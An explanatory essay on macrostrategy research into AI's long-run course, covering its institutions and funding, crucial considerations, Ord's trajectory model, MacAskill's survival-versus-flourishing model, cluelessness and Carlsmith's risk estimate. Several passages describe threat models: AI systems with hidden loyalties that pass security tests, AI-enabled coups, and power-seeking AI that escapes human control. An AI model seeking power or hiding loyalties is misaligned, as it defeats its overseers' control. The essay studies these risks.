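# Macrostrategy Research on the Long-Run Course of AI: Its Methods and Its Funding

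## What is macrostrategy research, and who does it?

Macrostrategy research is the study of what could change the course of civilisation for centuries or longer, and which of those changes people alive today could affect. Most researchers in the field now concentrate on *transformative AI*, meaning AI whose effects on society would be at least comparable to those of the industrial revolution. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pioneered the field, mainly at the University of Oxford, and it is still very small.

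The one-line definition above follows the EA Forum's entry *Macrostrategy*. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement to find the best ways of doing good and act on them. Bostrom's wording is similar, but his longtime colleague Anders Sandberg prefers a narrower definition. Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) describes the task as investigating which "crucial considerations" shape what is at stake for humanity. A crucial consideration is an argument that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct effort. Any careful estimate of a technology's long-run effects seems to count as macrostrategy under Bostrom's definition, but under Sandberg's it probably counts only if the result might change somebody's priorities.

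### What the researchers ask

*Macrostrategy research*, a May 2026 career review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes several kinds of work: sketching how critical periods might play out, looking for neglected problems, ranking the known ones, and asking what it would mean for civilisation to go well. Three examples give a better idea of the work than this list does.

The first is whether an intelligence explosion is likely, meaning a period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and progress becomes extremely fast. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote about this in March 2025, and their summary appears in *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, the home page of Forethought, a small research nonprofit. AI companies already use AI to write code, analyse papers and generate training data. If later systems could do the whole job, from framing a research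 question to testing the finished model, each improvement would help to produce the next, even without additional computer chips. This is a *software feedback loop*. But gains may get harder to find, so that each one takes more research effort than the last. Eth and Davidson read the evidence on how fast research effort has improved AI algorithms as suggesting that the loop could overcome these diminishing returns. They also consider two other limits, that training a system from scratch takes months and that experiments use a lot of computing power, and find possible ways round both. Their conclusion depends on AI eventually doing the whole job and on these workarounds succeeding, so a reader who doubts either need not accept it.

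Macrostrategy researchers also ask what a good future would contain. Measurement can't fully settle this question, since part of the dispute is over which moral theory to measure with. Much of the field's work deals with *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. In his *Better Futures* essays of August 2025, William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of Forethought, set out a complementary approach of improving the futures in which humanity survives. A *trajectory* is the path that the value or condition of civilisation follows over time. Two civilisations might both avoid extinction while one does far better than the other for a million years, and a count of catastrophes avoided would miss the difference. Researchers at Forethought also use the word "viatopia" for a state of the world that is very likely to lead to a very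 good future. They can aim for such a state before anyone has settled what the best destination is.

Other researchers look for risks that people are missing. In April 2025 Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. A coup today needs human supporters. Davidson and his coauthors describe three ways AI could change that: leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, developers could build in secret loyalties that security tests don't detect, and a few insiders could keep the most capable systems for their own use.

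Another candidate for a missed risk is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society bit by bit as AI takes over their roles. Opinions within Forethought have varied on how much work this risk deserves. One reason for doubt was that people would see the bad versions coming and stop them. A critic replied that seeing them coming would not be enough, because the problem is a social dilemma in which each company or country can gain by going along with a process that leaves everyone worse off. This disagreement is fairly typical of the field, in that both sides accept the scenario as coherent but disagree about how institutions would behave in circumstances nobody has observed.

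Other topics are odder. In MATS's *Forethought*, a call for applicants to a research training programme, the group offers to mentor people on when to hand power to superhuman AI, and on whether humans could pay a misaligned AI system (one whose aims differ from those its developers intended) to help them. Day to day, the work is mostly writing. In *a personal take on why you should work at forethought maybe*, a member of Forethought's staff describes the usual routine as reading and thinking, drafting a reasonably coherent document, collecting comments, and then writing new documents. The staff member did not think anyone there was running formal experiments.

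### Neighbouring fields

Technical safety researchers do scientific and engineering work to make AI systems behave as intended and to check that they do. AI governance researchers study the laws, company policies and international arrangements that could steer AI. Forecasters estimate how likely an event is or when it will happen. The Global Priorities Institute defined global priorities research as research that aims to identify, understand and address the world's most pressing problems, and its own work drew on philosophy, economics and psychology.

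People in all of these fields could take up the worry about coups, and each would want to know something different.

| Field | A question a researcher might ask about AI-enabled coups | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Macrostrategy research | Could AI remove the need for human supporters, and does the threat deserve effort next to others? | An argument, usually conditional, about what matters and why |
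| Technical safety research | How can an auditor find a loyalty that a developer has hidden in a model? | A method, with test results |
| AI governance research | What rules should apply when a government buys AI for its army? | A law, standard or design for an institution |
| Forecasting | By what year could AI systems do most military jobs? | A date or probability, which events can later check |
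| Global priorities research | How does preventing a lasting tyranny compare with saving lives now? | A theory or ranking for comparing causes |

*Community building* brings people, skills and connections into a field through courses, fellowships and conferences. It competes with research for donors.

In practice, the rows of the table overlap. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar ended their paper with advice that belongs in the second and third rows. They recommended that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties and that governments procure AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Macrostrategy overlaps even more with global priorities research, and 80,000 Hours used to call much of it "global priorities research". The entry on the EA Forum places macrostrategy close to the "foundational" side of that field and describes it as more abstract than the usual comparison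 of causes. Academics at the Global Priorities Institute also worked across rows. They published papers on population ethics, as well as work on designing AI agents that will let people shut them down, which most readers would classify as technical safety.

The work has no agreed name, and many of the people doing it don't use the word "macrostrategy". Even the Future of Humanity Institute, which popularised the word, described its scope in two different ways. Sandberg's history gives macrostrategy its own heading, separate from those for existential risk, AI alignment and AI governance. *Macrostrategy Research Group*, a page from the institute's old website, includes existential risk and the impact of superintelligence within macrostrategy, along with population ethics, game theory and the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why humans see no sign of alien civilisations).

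Some of this untidiness comes from how macrostrategy researchers work. Sandberg describes a habit of finding a neglected topic, showing that researchers could make progress on it, attracting people to it and then letting it go. AI governance followed roughly that course, growing from a worry among a few people into a field with its own research agenda. If the habit works, the topics that macrostrategy researchers develop furthest stop counting as macrostrategy, leaving the speculative ones.

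### From Oxford to the nonprofits

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 with money that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford. It started with three salaried researchers besides the director and was guaranteed for three years. In 2003, Bostrom had already published one of the field's basic arguments, that someone who simply adds up value across the future should care more about safety than speed. A civilisation spread across the universe could contain an enormous amount of value. Delay in getting there would lose some of that value, but extinction would lose all of it.

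For its first few years the institute mainly studied the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs or devices that improve thinking. By about 2010 its researchers considered that topic minor compared with global catastrophes and AI. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, but its chapter on AI grew until it replaced the original book. It was published in 2014 as *Superintelligence* and became a bestseller. The institute launched a programme on AI governance in 2017. Just before the pandemic, the institute's staff reached about 40, including several who worked on biological risks or in administration. According to Sandberg, the term "macrostrategy" emerged only in these later years, well after the work had started.

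From 2020, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from hiring and raising funds. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, who warns that his account is not unbiased, blames a "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy. He counts 308 emails to get one small grant paid into an account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that some former members also faulted the institute. One wrote that it kept suffering badly for being uncooperative, and another, Owen Cotton-Barratt, complained in his 2021 resignation letter that Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The university told the Oxford Times only that it regularly reviews its research structures and had decided on the closure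 after such a review. When Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* appeared, the Faculty had not publicly explained the freeze.

Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, gave Ough an explanation that seems to deserve more weight than the emails. He said that philosophers at Oxford valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that could improve the world. That mismatch would cause problems for macrostrategy researchers in most university departments.

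Grantmakers had meanwhile begun doing such research themselves. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, had a worldview investigations team that wrote long reports on the future of AI. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* includes Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power that would match a human brain (2020), Ajeya Cotra's report on when developers could afford to train transformative AI (2020), and Davidson's on how long it might take to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them (2023). The funder says that these writings do not represent an institutional view and that its staff often disagree. It later merged the team into a larger one that compares causes within global catastrophic risk.

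Oxford's other centre for this kind of work, the Global Priorities Institute, opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. By then, two successors to the older institutions existed outside the university. MacAskill, Davidson, Max Dalton and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started Forethought as a new team in mid-2024, using the legal and administrative structure of an earlier foundation for global priorities research. They named the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy's team as their models. Bostrom founded the other successor, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, and is listed as its Director of Research on his press page, *Media resources and contact information*. A forum commenter, in *Nick Bostrom’s website now lists him as “Principal Researcher, Macrostrategy Research Initiative”*, said it was registered as a company in August 2023, eight months before the Future of Humanity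 Institute closed.

### Who does the work in 2026

80,000 Hours lists eleven organisations where a person might be able to do macrostrategy research:

- Forethought, which it calls the clearest example of an organisation focused on AI macrostrategy
- the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development
- ACS Research, whose staff study neglected issues such as gradual disempowerment
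- Redwood Research, which works mainly on controlling and aligning AI systems but has published on broader strategy
- the Center on Long-Term Risk, through its "strategic readiness" agenda
- Macroscopic Ventures, which studies concentration of power and ways to avoid the worst futures, and makes grants for work on both
- Longview Philanthropy, whose grantmakers look into how the future could be made better
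- Coefficient Giving, mainly through its Short Timelines Special Projects team
- the Futures Team at the Future of Life Institute
- the Existential Hope team at the Foresight Institute
- Rethink Priorities, which has a Worldview Investigations Team that works mostly on topics other than AI, and a new AI strategy team that had not yet published anything

For several of these groups macrostrategy is a sideline, and three of them also make grants. Bostrom's Initiative is not listed, although 80,000 Hours recommends following Bostrom, whom it counts as an independent researcher along with Carlsmith, Eric Drexler and Richard Ngo. Almost no universities are listed either. Academics can work on these questions, but the review's guess is that this is usually less effective, because they get less useful feedback and have fewer ways to put their findings to use.

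The same review estimates that "probably only dozens" of people do dedicated, AI-relevant macrostrategy research. It gives no tally, and the total must depend on how one counts a Redwood researcher who writes one strategy post a year, or a grantmaker who spends a month on a report. The figure seems believable as a rough estimate, since the Future of Humanity Institute alone had about 40 staff at its peak, across all its subjects. The number may be rising. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) reported that the group was in the middle of a hiring round and wanted to expand.

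At least one group on the list has since broadened its work. The AI Futures Project had been known for predictions, but in July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presents as a road map rather than a forecast (its author wrote some of the plan). The plan runs year by year to 2040 and depends on the United States and China regulating AI jointly. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes its central proposal as a temporary pause in frontier AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor that the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped more politically skilled people would turn it into a plan that could win support.

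## How do researchers decide which questions matter?

A plan like *AI 2040: Plan A* starts from the view that slowing AI down is worth aiming for. Much macrostrategy research happens earlier, when it isn't yet clear whether pursuing an aim would help or whether something else matters more. Nobody can run an experiment on the next thousand years, so at this stage researchers work mostly with arguments, definitions and very simple models.

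### Arguments that reverse a conclusion

In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk he gave in Oxford, Bostrom (2014) described a hiker who is fine-tuning a route and working out how much water to carry, then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose. The needle could be pointing anywhere, so all the careful adjustment is now worthless. A crucial consideration does the same to a plan for improving the world. For people who judge actions by expected value (the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability), Bostrom defined it more precisely as a consideration that radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal.

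He used the term "deliberation ladder" for a series of such considerations that bear on one subgoal and point in opposite directions. One of his examples is whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the scale of molecules. He took parts of this example from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*.

1. Fund it, because it could bring better medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
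2. Don't fund it, because armies and terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction.
3. Fund it, because somebody will develop it sooner or later, and if responsible people hold back then irresponsible people will get there first.
4. Don't add funding, because the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare.
5. Fund it now, because nobody prepares seriously until a huge project is under way. A project that starts earlier starts from a lower base and takes longer, which gives more time for preparation.
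6. Oppose extra funding, because it would be better for superintelligence to come first. Superintelligence could remove the risk from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little about the risk from superintelligence.
7. Don't oppose it, because a small group can't stop the field and would make enemies of its scientists. Befriend them and try to get some safeguards added.

Each step adds something that seems to matter more than the step before it, without refuting that step. At step 4, for example, it is still true that irresponsible people might build the technology. Most steps also rest on claims that researchers could investigate, such as whether serious safety work waits for a large project. The ladder is therefore also a list of research topics, which may be its main practical use. Step 6 needs a bigger assumption, that people will eventually develop every generally useful technology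 that is possible unless civilisation collapses. Bostrom called this the technological completion conjecture. Anyone who thinks societies can give up a technology for good would reject step 6, and probably step 3 too.

Bostrom saw no clear reason to think step 7 is the last. He suggested that reversals are common in this area partly because people have so little experience of it. Billions of people have tried to have a healthy family and a decent career and have learned a lot about what works, but nobody has that kind of feedback about the far future.

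Bostrom's partial remedy comes from chess. A player can't calculate every line to the end of the game, so a good player looks some moves ahead and then scores the position by rough signs, such as how many pieces are left and how safe the king is. For the long-term future, Bostrom proposed the rule of thumb "maxipok", which means maximising the probability of an outcome without an existential catastrophe, which he calls an "OK outcome". He also wanted lower-level "signposts", quantities that people can see how to affect and be fairly sure they want more or less of. "Maximise expected value" fails as a signpost because it doesn't help with any particular decision. The number of people in a room also fails because, although it's easy to change, it's hard to know whether more would be better.

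In his tentative list of signposts, he favoured faster progress on controlling AI, more international cooperation and slower progress in computer hardware. Faster hardware would probably bring AI sooner and let people build it with less understanding. He couldn't tell whether faster economic growth was good or bad.

Bostrom also advised people who suspect that more reversals are coming to avoid hasty steps they can't undo, pay for more analysis, and help civilisation get better at deliberating wisely. He said they should take some account of moral theories they doubt when making decisions, and that they can put more weight on nearer and more convenient goals while their overall view stays unstable.

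Another suggestion was to change one's estimates by less than a new argument seems to justify. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder values a programme at +100 and then encounters an argument that its value is −60. If half of such arguments are later refuted, restoring the original estimate, the funder should settle on 0.5 × (−60) + 0.5 × 100 = +20. The programme looks much worse than before but still worth having. Nobody has a good count of how often such arguments are refuted, so the funder has to guess that proportion.

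### Turning a worry into questions

A crucial consideration is only useful if somebody can work out whether it's true, and many start as vague worries. The remedy is disentanglement research, which separates ideas and questions in an area where people have not yet settled the basic concepts, questions or methods. EA Forum's *Disentanglement research* traces the term to a 2017 post by Carrick Flynn, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Flynn gave Bostrom as an example of someone good at it.

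Take the worry that countries will race to build advanced AI and that the race will end badly. As it stands, nobody could be given this as a project. But it contains several questions:

- Would the country that got there first keep its lead, or would others catch up within months?
- Can governments tell how far ahead or behind they are?
- How much safety work do developers drop when they are in a hurry?
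- Could inspectors verify an agreement to slow down?

An economist could start on the question about catching up, and an arms control specialist on the one about inspection. Their answers can also be combined. If leads don't last, there is less to gain from racing, and an agreement that looked hopeless might be in everybody's interest. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar similarly separated three routes to an AI-enabled coup.

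An obvious weakness of the method is that people can divide up a subject neatly without knowing much about it. Governments, armies and AI companies are complicated, and someone who has spent ten years inside one might need only a few minutes to see that an outsider's tidy hypotheses leave out how decisions get made. So people with that experience probably need to review the questions before anyone builds a research programme on them.

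*Tips for conducting worldview investigations* (2022), written from inside Open Philanthropy, gives a procedure for trying to answer the big questions once they are clear. Its author thought that work on AI risk lacked *strategic clarity*, meaning that people didn't know well enough which intermediate goals were worth pursuing. An *intermediate goal* is a concrete aim, such as a policy or a safety practice, that people pursue because it should make good long-term outcomes more likely. The author thought it was very hard to tell which of these goals would reduce the risk from AI and which would increase it.

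A worldview investigation is a fairly thorough report that ends in a best-guess numerical answer to a fundamental question, such as when transformative AI will arrive or how hard it will be to align. The advice on writing one goes roughly like this:

1. Attack the important question directly and reach a number, even though much of it will lack justification and will need revising.
2. Show rough drafts early to people who have done this kind of work.
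3. State how confident you are in each claim and where the confidence comes from, since there won't be time or evidence to settle most of the sub-questions.
4. Leave a side issue alone, however interesting, if it's unlikely to change the approximate answer.

Some of the resulting reports are very long. Open Philanthropy's series on the arrival of transformative AI, whose numerical models need a separate explanation, comes to about 1,185 pages. A 2017 report on which beings are conscious ran to about 485 pages and helped the funder decide to extend its animal welfare grants to fish. It is fairly rare to be able to name a decision that such a report affected.

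The author also claimed that one-off papers of under 100 pages typically add little to strategic understanding. A commenter found this odd, because most fields advance through short papers that other people criticise and build on. They argued over Saif Khan's series on the computer chip supply chain. The author could not tell from the first five papers whether Khan was making strategic progress, and saw a well-tested case for particular policies only around the eighth, about two years in. The commenter took this as evidence that short pieces work. The author replied that they work when one person or team writes the whole series, and that different authors almost never achieve the same result by building on each other's papers.

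One series can't settle this. But the author's view, if correct, is awkward for a small field that runs mostly on short documents.

### The area under the curve

Even a well-answered question may not matter much, so researchers also need a way to compare the stakes. Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, offers a mathematical one. Picture a graph with time along the bottom and, on the vertical axis, the value that humanity achieves per year. Ord writes v(t) for the height of the curve at time t, and τ for the time at which humanity's future ends. The total value of the future is the area under the curve:

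V = ∫v(t)dt, taken from t = 0 (now) to t = τ

This also equals the curve's average height, v̄, multiplied by its length, τ. An action that changes the future gives a new curve. The action's worth is the area between the two curves, counted as negative wherever the new curve is lower.

Ord leaves open what the value consists of. It could be happiness minus suffering, or include art, knowledge or equality. But it must be possible to add it up sensibly, and each part must belong to a particular time. These conditions rule out some moral theories, such as the view that what matters is the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. Ord also counts a benefit in the year 5000 as equal to the same benefit today, whereas most economists would discount the later benefit.

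He distinguishes four simple changes to the curve. An *advancement* moves the whole curve earlier, so humanity reaches every later stage, say, a year sooner. A *speed-up* compresses it, so people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. A *gain* lifts the curve by the same amount at every time, as saving a species might. An *enhancement* multiplies its height by the same factor at every time, as better values might if they permanently guided humanity.

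The formula for an advancement shows how the method works. Moving the curve a year earlier skips one year at today's level. If something outside human control fixes the end date, such as the sun burning out, humanity also gets one extra year at the final level. Everything in between is the same, only earlier. So the benefit is the difference between the final value per year and today's, multiplied by the length of the shift. But if the end comes from something humanity does, such as inventing a technology that destroys it, the end also moves a year earlier. With no extra year to make up for the skipped one, the advancement is a small loss.

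The table applies Ord's formulas to an invented future that lasts a million years. That future is worth 1 unit a year today, 8 units a year at the end and 5 units a year on average, for a total of 5 million units.

| Change | Formula for the value added | Size of the change | Result in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement, end date fixed | (final value − present value) × years advanced | 1 year | +7 |
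| Advancement, end date moves too | −present value × years advanced | 1 year | −1 |
| Speed-up by a factor γ, end date fixed | (final value − average value) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ | γ = 1.001 | +2,997 |
| Speed-up by a factor γ, end date moves too | −average value × (1 − 1/γ) × τ | γ = 1.001 | −4,995 |
| Gain | τ × amount gained per year | 0.001 units | +1,000 |
| Enhancement by a factor γ | (γ − 1) × average value × τ | γ = 1.001 | +5,000 |

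The advancement is worth so little because its value doesn't grow with the length of the future. If this future lasted a billion years with the same heights, the year's advance would still be worth 7 units, while the gain and the enhancement would each be worth a thousand times more than before. Some comparisons don't depend on how long humanity lasts. For example, an enhancement is worth more than a gain whenever the percentage by which it raises the curve is larger than the gain as a percentage of average value.

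Reducing a near-term existential risk has almost exactly the same effect as an enhancement. If the chance of survival rises from 80% to 80.08%, the expected value of the whole future rises by a factor of 1.001. Ord estimates that, for a species with a million years ahead of it, bringing all progress forward by a year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near future. He thinks the improvement in survival is much more achievable, because advancing progress by a year might take roughly a year's work from everyone alive.

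Most attempts to improve the future face the problem that somebody else might have done the same thing later. A scientist who makes a discovery ten years early has produced at best an advancement, even if people benefit from the discovery forever. Ord suspects that the agricultural revolution was also an advancement, because farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world. Work to prevent extinction is less vulnerable to this problem, because extinction can't be put right later. Work to improve humanity's values might be too, if some generation is going to settle those values permanently.

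Ord acknowledges that the framework is idealised. Real actions combine these changes and advance some kinds of progress more than others, and the framework compares single futures, whereas a decision-maker faces many possible ones. It seems most useful for showing which fact a comparison depends on. For instance, whether a speed-up is good or bad depends heavily on whether it brings humanity's end closer.

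### Surviving or flourishing

If existential risk reduction and enhancement both multiply the whole future, it is natural to ask which of them has more room left. MacAskill took this up in the *Better Futures* series. The series' model has two factors:

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

S, for surviving, is the probability that humanity gets through this century without a near-total loss of value. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives in this sense. MacAskill measures F as a share of the "best feasible future", which is roughly how things would turn out if they went exceptionally well.

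Suppose survival (S) is 0.8 and flourishing (F) is 0.10, so that the future is worth 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 of the best feasible one. Raising S by ten percentage points, to 0.9, increases this to 0.09, while raising F by ten points, to 0.20, increases it to 0.16. The improvement in flourishing does eight times as much good. But equal proportional improvements do equal good, since raising either S to 0.9 or F to 0.1125 is a 12.5% improvement and gives 0.09. So the example favours work on flourishing only if raising F by ten points takes less than eight times as much effort as raising S by ten points.

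In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) puts the chance of survival (S) above 80% and flourishing (F), the value of the future if we survive, below 10% of the best feasible future. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, removing all risk to survival would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72%, or 36 times as much. In a supplement to MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), he and Philip Trammell give a range for this ratio from 1.9 (with S at 0.65 and F at 0.5) to 9,801 (with S at 0.99 and F at 0.01), and they settle on something like 100.

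Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that flourishing could be this low because the value of a future may be the product of many factors, so one serious failure would greatly reduce the total. A society might be rich, free and peaceful and still mistreat vast numbers of conscious digital beings. To use invented numbers again, a civilisation that scored 0.8 on each of ten independent factors would achieve only about 0.11 of what was possible. Someone who thinks that freedom, peace and plenty are enough to achieve most of what is possible might set F at 0.7 instead. With S still at 0.8, the ratio would fall from 36 to about 1.7. Much of the case therefore depends on a moral judgement about how good a merely very pleasant future would be.

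Treating S and F as separate is another simplification, and MacAskill and Trammell show how it can mislead. They imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In the well-run world, flourishing is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%, while in the badly run world, flourishing is 1% and the risk is 38%. If somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, because most catastrophes happen in badly run worlds. The expected flourishing of the saved future is therefore only 1.9%, rather than the 10% one would get by averaging the two worlds.

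In that example, the link between the factors counts against work on survival, but it could also count in favor. MacAskill and Trammell mention that if a given amount of computing power can yield far more capability than people now think, both an AI takeover and extremely valuable futures are more likely. They consider this argument weaker but debatable.

Some actions also affect both survival and flourishing. A government that watched everyone might prevent engineered pandemics but leave humanity with a much worse future. The line between surviving and flourishing is also hard to draw. MacAskill and Trammell concede that their definition counts some human coups as failures to survive and others as failures to flourish.

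MacAskill regards tractability, meaning how much progress a given effort produces, as the strongest argument against his view. The supplement roughly estimates that the problem of flourishing is 100 times as large as the problem of survival and 10 to 100 times as neglected. Multiplying these estimates would favor flourishing by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Yet MacAskill is confident only that the two are "in the same ballpark". That makes sense if he thinks progress on flourishing might be a thousand or more times harder, or if he doesn't trust the estimates enough to multiply them. Either way, his conclusion depends heavily on tractability, the factor with the least evidence.

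*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critique on the EA Forum, finds the series surprisingly robust on the whole but argues that MacAskill overstates how well people can predict their effects on a world with superintelligence. For example, a space treaty signed now might fix the rules before AI could have helped governments write better ones. The critique accepts that this century's events may have permanent effects but finds no evidence in the series that their effects on value are predictable, and a funder needs both permanence and predictability.

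The same critic objects that factors between zero and one leave out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one in which humanity spreads suffering wildlife across the universe. If F were −0.10, raising S from 0.8 to 0.9 would lower the expected value from −0.08 to −0.09, so work on survival would do harm. MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive. MacAskill takes the risk of astronomical suffering seriously, but he expects such futures to be less common than missed opportunities for good ones.

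A future with a low positive F can still be good. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned that the scale can make a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one sound barren, even though our own world with all its pain removed might score no higher.

### The cluelessness objection

Near the end of his 2014 talk, Bostrom imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everyone a little time. But the list's main long-run effect might be to bring advanced AI slightly closer, before anyone is ready for it, in which case it may have made the world worse in expectation. If it's unclear whether such a small kindness does more good than harm, it's fair to ask whether this is clear for any action. Philosophers use *cluelessness* to mean having no adequate basis for judging whether an action's long-run effects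 are good or bad overall.

Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) separates a harmless version of this problem from a serious one. A driver who stops to let somebody cross the road delays other people by a few seconds, which may eventually change who meets whom and which children are born. One of those children could become a tyrant, but could just as easily stop one. The driver has no more reason to expect one outcome than the other, so the possibilities cancel and the driver can ignore them.

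In the serious version, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Donating malaria nets saves children's lives, but it may also affect population growth, and there are arguments for that being good or bad in the long run. These don't cancel out, because they are different arguments with different evidence. The nanotechnology ladder looks like another case of this.

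Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) considers how imprecise probabilities might affect decisions. For example, if a programme will turn out either +100 or −100, and the evidence supports any probability of success between 0.4 and 0.7 (invented numbers), its expected value is between −20 and +40. The maximality rule lets a person choose an option unless some alternative is better on every reasonable set of probabilities. The programme is better than doing nothing on some probabilities and worse on others, so the rule permits either choice. Mogensen argued that, on such a view, donors who count long-run effects may not be required to prefer an effective malaria charity to one that grants wishes to sick children. The same reasoning would undermine most rankings of causes, including those in *Better Futures*.

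In more recent work, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that the problem is worse because of "unawareness", meaning that people haven't thought of many possible outcomes and understand others only vaguely. It's hard to see how anyone could give a well-founded probability to an outcome they have never thought of. In Bostrom's terms, the undiscovered steps of the ladder might matter more than the known ones, and nobody can say which way they would change the conclusion.

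One reply is that people have to act anyway, so they should form a single best estimate and act on it. The advice on worldview investigations recommends roughly this. Others can then criticise the number and improve it. DiGiovanni and others who favour ranges of probability can answer that having to choose doesn't create evidence, and that someone who picks 0.55 from a range of 0.4 to 0.7 has only hidden the problem.

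Another reply is to focus on events that are close in time and permanent in effect. Ord points out that an existential catastrophe could happen within our lifetimes, that recovery would be impossible, and that people could prevent it. Someone working to prevent extinction only has to predict the next few decades, because its effects would be permanent. This requires far fewer guesses, but one must still believe that the future is worth having and that the particular action lowers the risk. Bostrom's ladder was about existential risk from the start, and it still reversed six times.

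Bostrom himself prefers a third approach, which is to build up civilisation's capacity to deliberate. Like MacAskill's viatopia, it doesn't depend on knowing what the best future is. Wiser people would presumably handle the considerations nobody has thought of yet. Bostrom admitted that a further crucial consideration could overturn this approach too, but he still thought it a reasonable guess.

Donors to hospitals and malaria charities face the same unknown long-run effects, but they can point to patients who got better. Macrostrategy researchers usually have no such result, and some funders have withheld money because they were unsure whether an action would do good or harm. In practice, people disagree about whether research can reduce this uncertainty. If careful work can show, for example, that serious preparation for a dangerous technology begins before there is a large project, it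 rules out one consideration and makes the next decision easier. But if DiGiovanni is right about unawareness, each answer may leave the larger unknowns mostly unchanged.

MacAskill notes that many people who worked on preventing astronomical suffering found it so hard to identify helpful actions that they concluded they were clueless. He took this difficulty as one reason to favour work on making good futures better, though he said he was far from certain.

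## How are the possible courses of AI put into numbers?

To reach a best estimate that others can criticise, researchers combine smaller quantities that seem easier to judge, such as the chance that one step follows another or the rate at which software improves. The arithmetic is mostly simple. The difficulty is usually one or two inputs that nobody has measured well, and careful people who disagree about those inputs can reach very different estimates.

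### Multiplying the steps of an argument

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke one fear about AI into six claims. The fear is that people will build AI systems that seek power over humans in unintended ways, and then lose control of them. Carlsmith had in mind what he called APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and their picture of the world is accurate enough to show how having power over people would help.

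He gave each claim a probability on the assumption that all the claims before it are true. The running product of these probabilities is the chance that all the claims up to that point are true.

| Claim | Probability, given the claims above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
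| It is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

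Carlsmith's estimate was about 5% by 2070. He chose that year partly because many of his readers, or their children, should live long enough to see whether he was right.

Doubling any number in a product doubles the answer, so the numbers worth debating are those that could plausibly double. The two 40% figures have much more room to rise than the 95%, which is already almost at its limit. Someone who puts the chance that building safe systems is much harder at 80% instead of 40% gets a total of about 10%. If they also doubt that humans could contain the problem once it started, and double the other 40% figure, the total is about 21%.

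Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he added a note that it had risen to more than 10%. He also warned that he was giving subjective probabilities to loosely worded claims. He said he wanted to lay out the argument so that people could disagree with particular parts of it.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, who later co-wrote a book calling for a global ban on advanced AI, put the probability of catastrophe at about 77% and thought that figure a bit low. He used three claims instead of Carlsmith's six. He gave an 85% chance that APS systems would be possible by 2070, a 95% chance that safe ones would be much harder to build, and a 95% chance that catastrophe would follow from there (0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77).

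The two lists don't match exactly, but grouping Carlsmith's claims to fit Soares's shows roughly where the gap comes from. Soares's estimate for timing is only 1.3 times Carlsmith's. For incentives and difficulty together, Soares gives 95% and Carlsmith gives 32% (0.80 × 0.40), a ratio of about three. For everything that follows, Soares gives 95% and Carlsmith about 25%, a ratio of nearly four. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether people would notice the problem and deal with it in time. But timing matters more to Soares than these figures suggest, because he gave much better odds when Carlsmith asked about AI that arrived only after 2070.

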